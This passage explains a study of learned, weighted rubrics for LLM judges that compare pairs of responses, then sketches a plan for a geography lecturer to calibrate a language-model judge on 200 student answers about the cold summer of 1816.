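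Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Support Vector Rubrics* to compare several sources of criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge throughout, accuracy was 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% with the human-written ones. They argue that models write criteria describing good responses in general, such as being clear and complete, but the judge needs criteria that separate two responses of similar quality.

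Their algorithm therefore starts from about 35,000 pairs in which people had already chosen the better response. For each pair, a model receives both responses, labeled as winner and loser, and proposes two to six criteria that the winner meets better than the loser. The program then merges near-duplicates, which leaves a bank of about 1,000 criteria.

Next it learns how much each criterion should count. For every criterion, the judge decides whether each response passes and which does better, and the program turns this into a number z. If only response A passes, z starts at 1. If only B passes, it starts at −1, and otherwise at 0. The program then adds 0.25 if A does better on the criterion and subtracts 0.25 if B does. The margin in favour of A is

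F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + …

where w is a criterion's general importance and α is its relevance to this request, which a small neural network estimates from the request's wording. The program adjusts the weights so that F comes out clearly positive for the responses people preferred.

Suppose someone asks for a short email and people prefer reply A, which is brief, to reply B, which adds several unrequested topics. Three criteria apply:

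| Criterion | z | Weight (α × w) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to what the user asked for | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Covers the subject fully | −1.25 | 0.3 | −0.375 |
| Sounds friendly | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Margin | | | 0.40 |

If the first two criteria each had a weight of 0.45, they would cancel out and the margin would be only 0.025. The program treats any pair with a margin of 0.2 or less as a "support pair", one that the current criteria barely separate or rank wrongly. For each support pair, a model writes another response that looks plausible but is worse than the winner in an important way. The program uses the support pairs and the new responses to propose more criteria, then drops those that are redundant or rarely useful. It does this over three rounds. To judge a new pair, it picks six criteria based only on the request, before the judge sees either response.

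This raised accuracy to 82.8%, almost the same as with human rubrics. The bank also worked for four other judges without retraining, with accuracy between 77.4% and 82.4%, whereas the optimised prompts suited only one model.

The wording of the criteria mattered less than choosing and weighting them. When Sun and colleagues had the model describe good responses instead of contrasting winning responses with losing ones, accuracy fell to 73.5%. When they kept the six selected criteria but weighted them equally, it fell to 64.3%. A single well-chosen criterion per request gave 81.5%. An expert who lists six criteria worth one mark each may therefore give too little weight to the most important one.

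The method may not match human rubrics in general. On three broader tests of the same kind, it averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge with no criteria. Nearly half of *RubricBench* concerns code, science or mathematics, but by the paper's count the program almost never picked criteria about those subjects. It did well there by using general ones. Criteria such as avoiding unrequested material may work unusually well on this test because its designers looked for pairs in which the worse response was longer. Some of the test pairs also come from the collection the program learned from, although the researchers removed overlapping texts.

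The learned and human criteria also led to different mistakes. Both led to the right verdict on 798 of the 1,147 pairs, only the learned ones on 152, only the human ones on 155, and neither on 42. A judge that always knew which set to trust would be right on 96% of pairs. In one case, a user wanted a personal statement polished. The learned criteria led the judge to prefer a tidy list of suggestions to the polished statement, because none of the selected criteria covered whether the response had done the requested task. A person who writes a rubric from the request is unlikely to forget that, but may not foresee faults that only show up when two real answers are compared.

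### Two hours, 200 answers and one judge

An expert can't compare 35,000 pairs, but the same ideas work on a small scale. The following plan is an untested illustration. The geography lecturer has two hours, 200 answers about the cold summer of 1816 and one language model as the judge. The lecturer takes three minutes to mark an answer, or four to mark it and write a sentence of reasons.

Before reading anything, the lecturer has a computer draw 20 answers at random and puts them away for testing.

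| Minutes | What the lecturer does |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Skims a dozen of the other 180 answers and writes the criteria |
| 20–52 | Marks eight answers, mostly borderline, criterion by criterion and with reasons |
| 52–60 | Rewords any criterion that those marks contradict |
| 60–120 | Marks the 20 test answers without seeing the judge's marks |

The criteria fit on a few lines, with short examples inside them:

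- Sunlight, 4 marks: links the eruption to less sunlight reaching Europe (e.g., "dimmed the sun", "reflected the sun's heat").
- Duration, 4, 1 or 0 marks: 4 for naming something that stays in the air for a year or more (e.g., sulphate droplets, a sulphur haze); 1 for blaming only ash or dust; 0 for no explanation.
- Source, 2 marks: cites something a reader could find (e.g., a named book or article, but not "my notes").
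- Anything correct and relevant that this list leaves out: don't mark the answer, but send it to the lecturer.

The second criterion puts full and partial credit on the same line so that the judge can't award both, which the chemistry judge seems to have done. The last criterion catches a student who mentions the eruption of 1809.

To find borderline answers, the lecturer has the judge mark the 180 answers twice with the draft criteria, once strictly and once generously. This takes none of the lecturer's time. The marks change most where the wording of the criteria leaves room for doubt. One answer might give "volcanic gases" as the cause without naming sulphur, and another might cite "a BBC documentary". The lecturer picks six of these answers, including, if possible, one that just earns the marks and one that just misses them for each criterion. The lecturer then adds a clearly excellent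 answer and a clearly poor one, so that the examples cover the whole scale. At least one of the eight should be long, unsourced and low-scoring, to keep the judge from rewarding length.

All eight go into the prompt below the criteria, with their marks and reasons. If a mark contradicts the criteria, the lecturer rewords them. For example, if "volcanic gases" deserves 4 marks, the lecturer adds it to the brackets after "sulphur haze".

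The judge then marks the 20 test answers using the full prompt. The lecturer compares the judge's average error with the average error from giving every answer the lecturer's average mark, checks the rank correlation, and looks at each criterion separately. The test answers have to be a random sample, because choosing borderline ones would make the judge look less accurate than it is on the rest of the pile.

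Twenty answers are enough to show that a judge can't tell good work from bad, but not to choose between two decent prompts. If the rank correlation is 0.8, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.55 and 0.92. If it is near zero, the lecturer should read the worst disagreements and rewrite the criteria. Because the 20 answers will have helped to shape the new prompt, the next test will need fresh ones, which will take another hour to mark.
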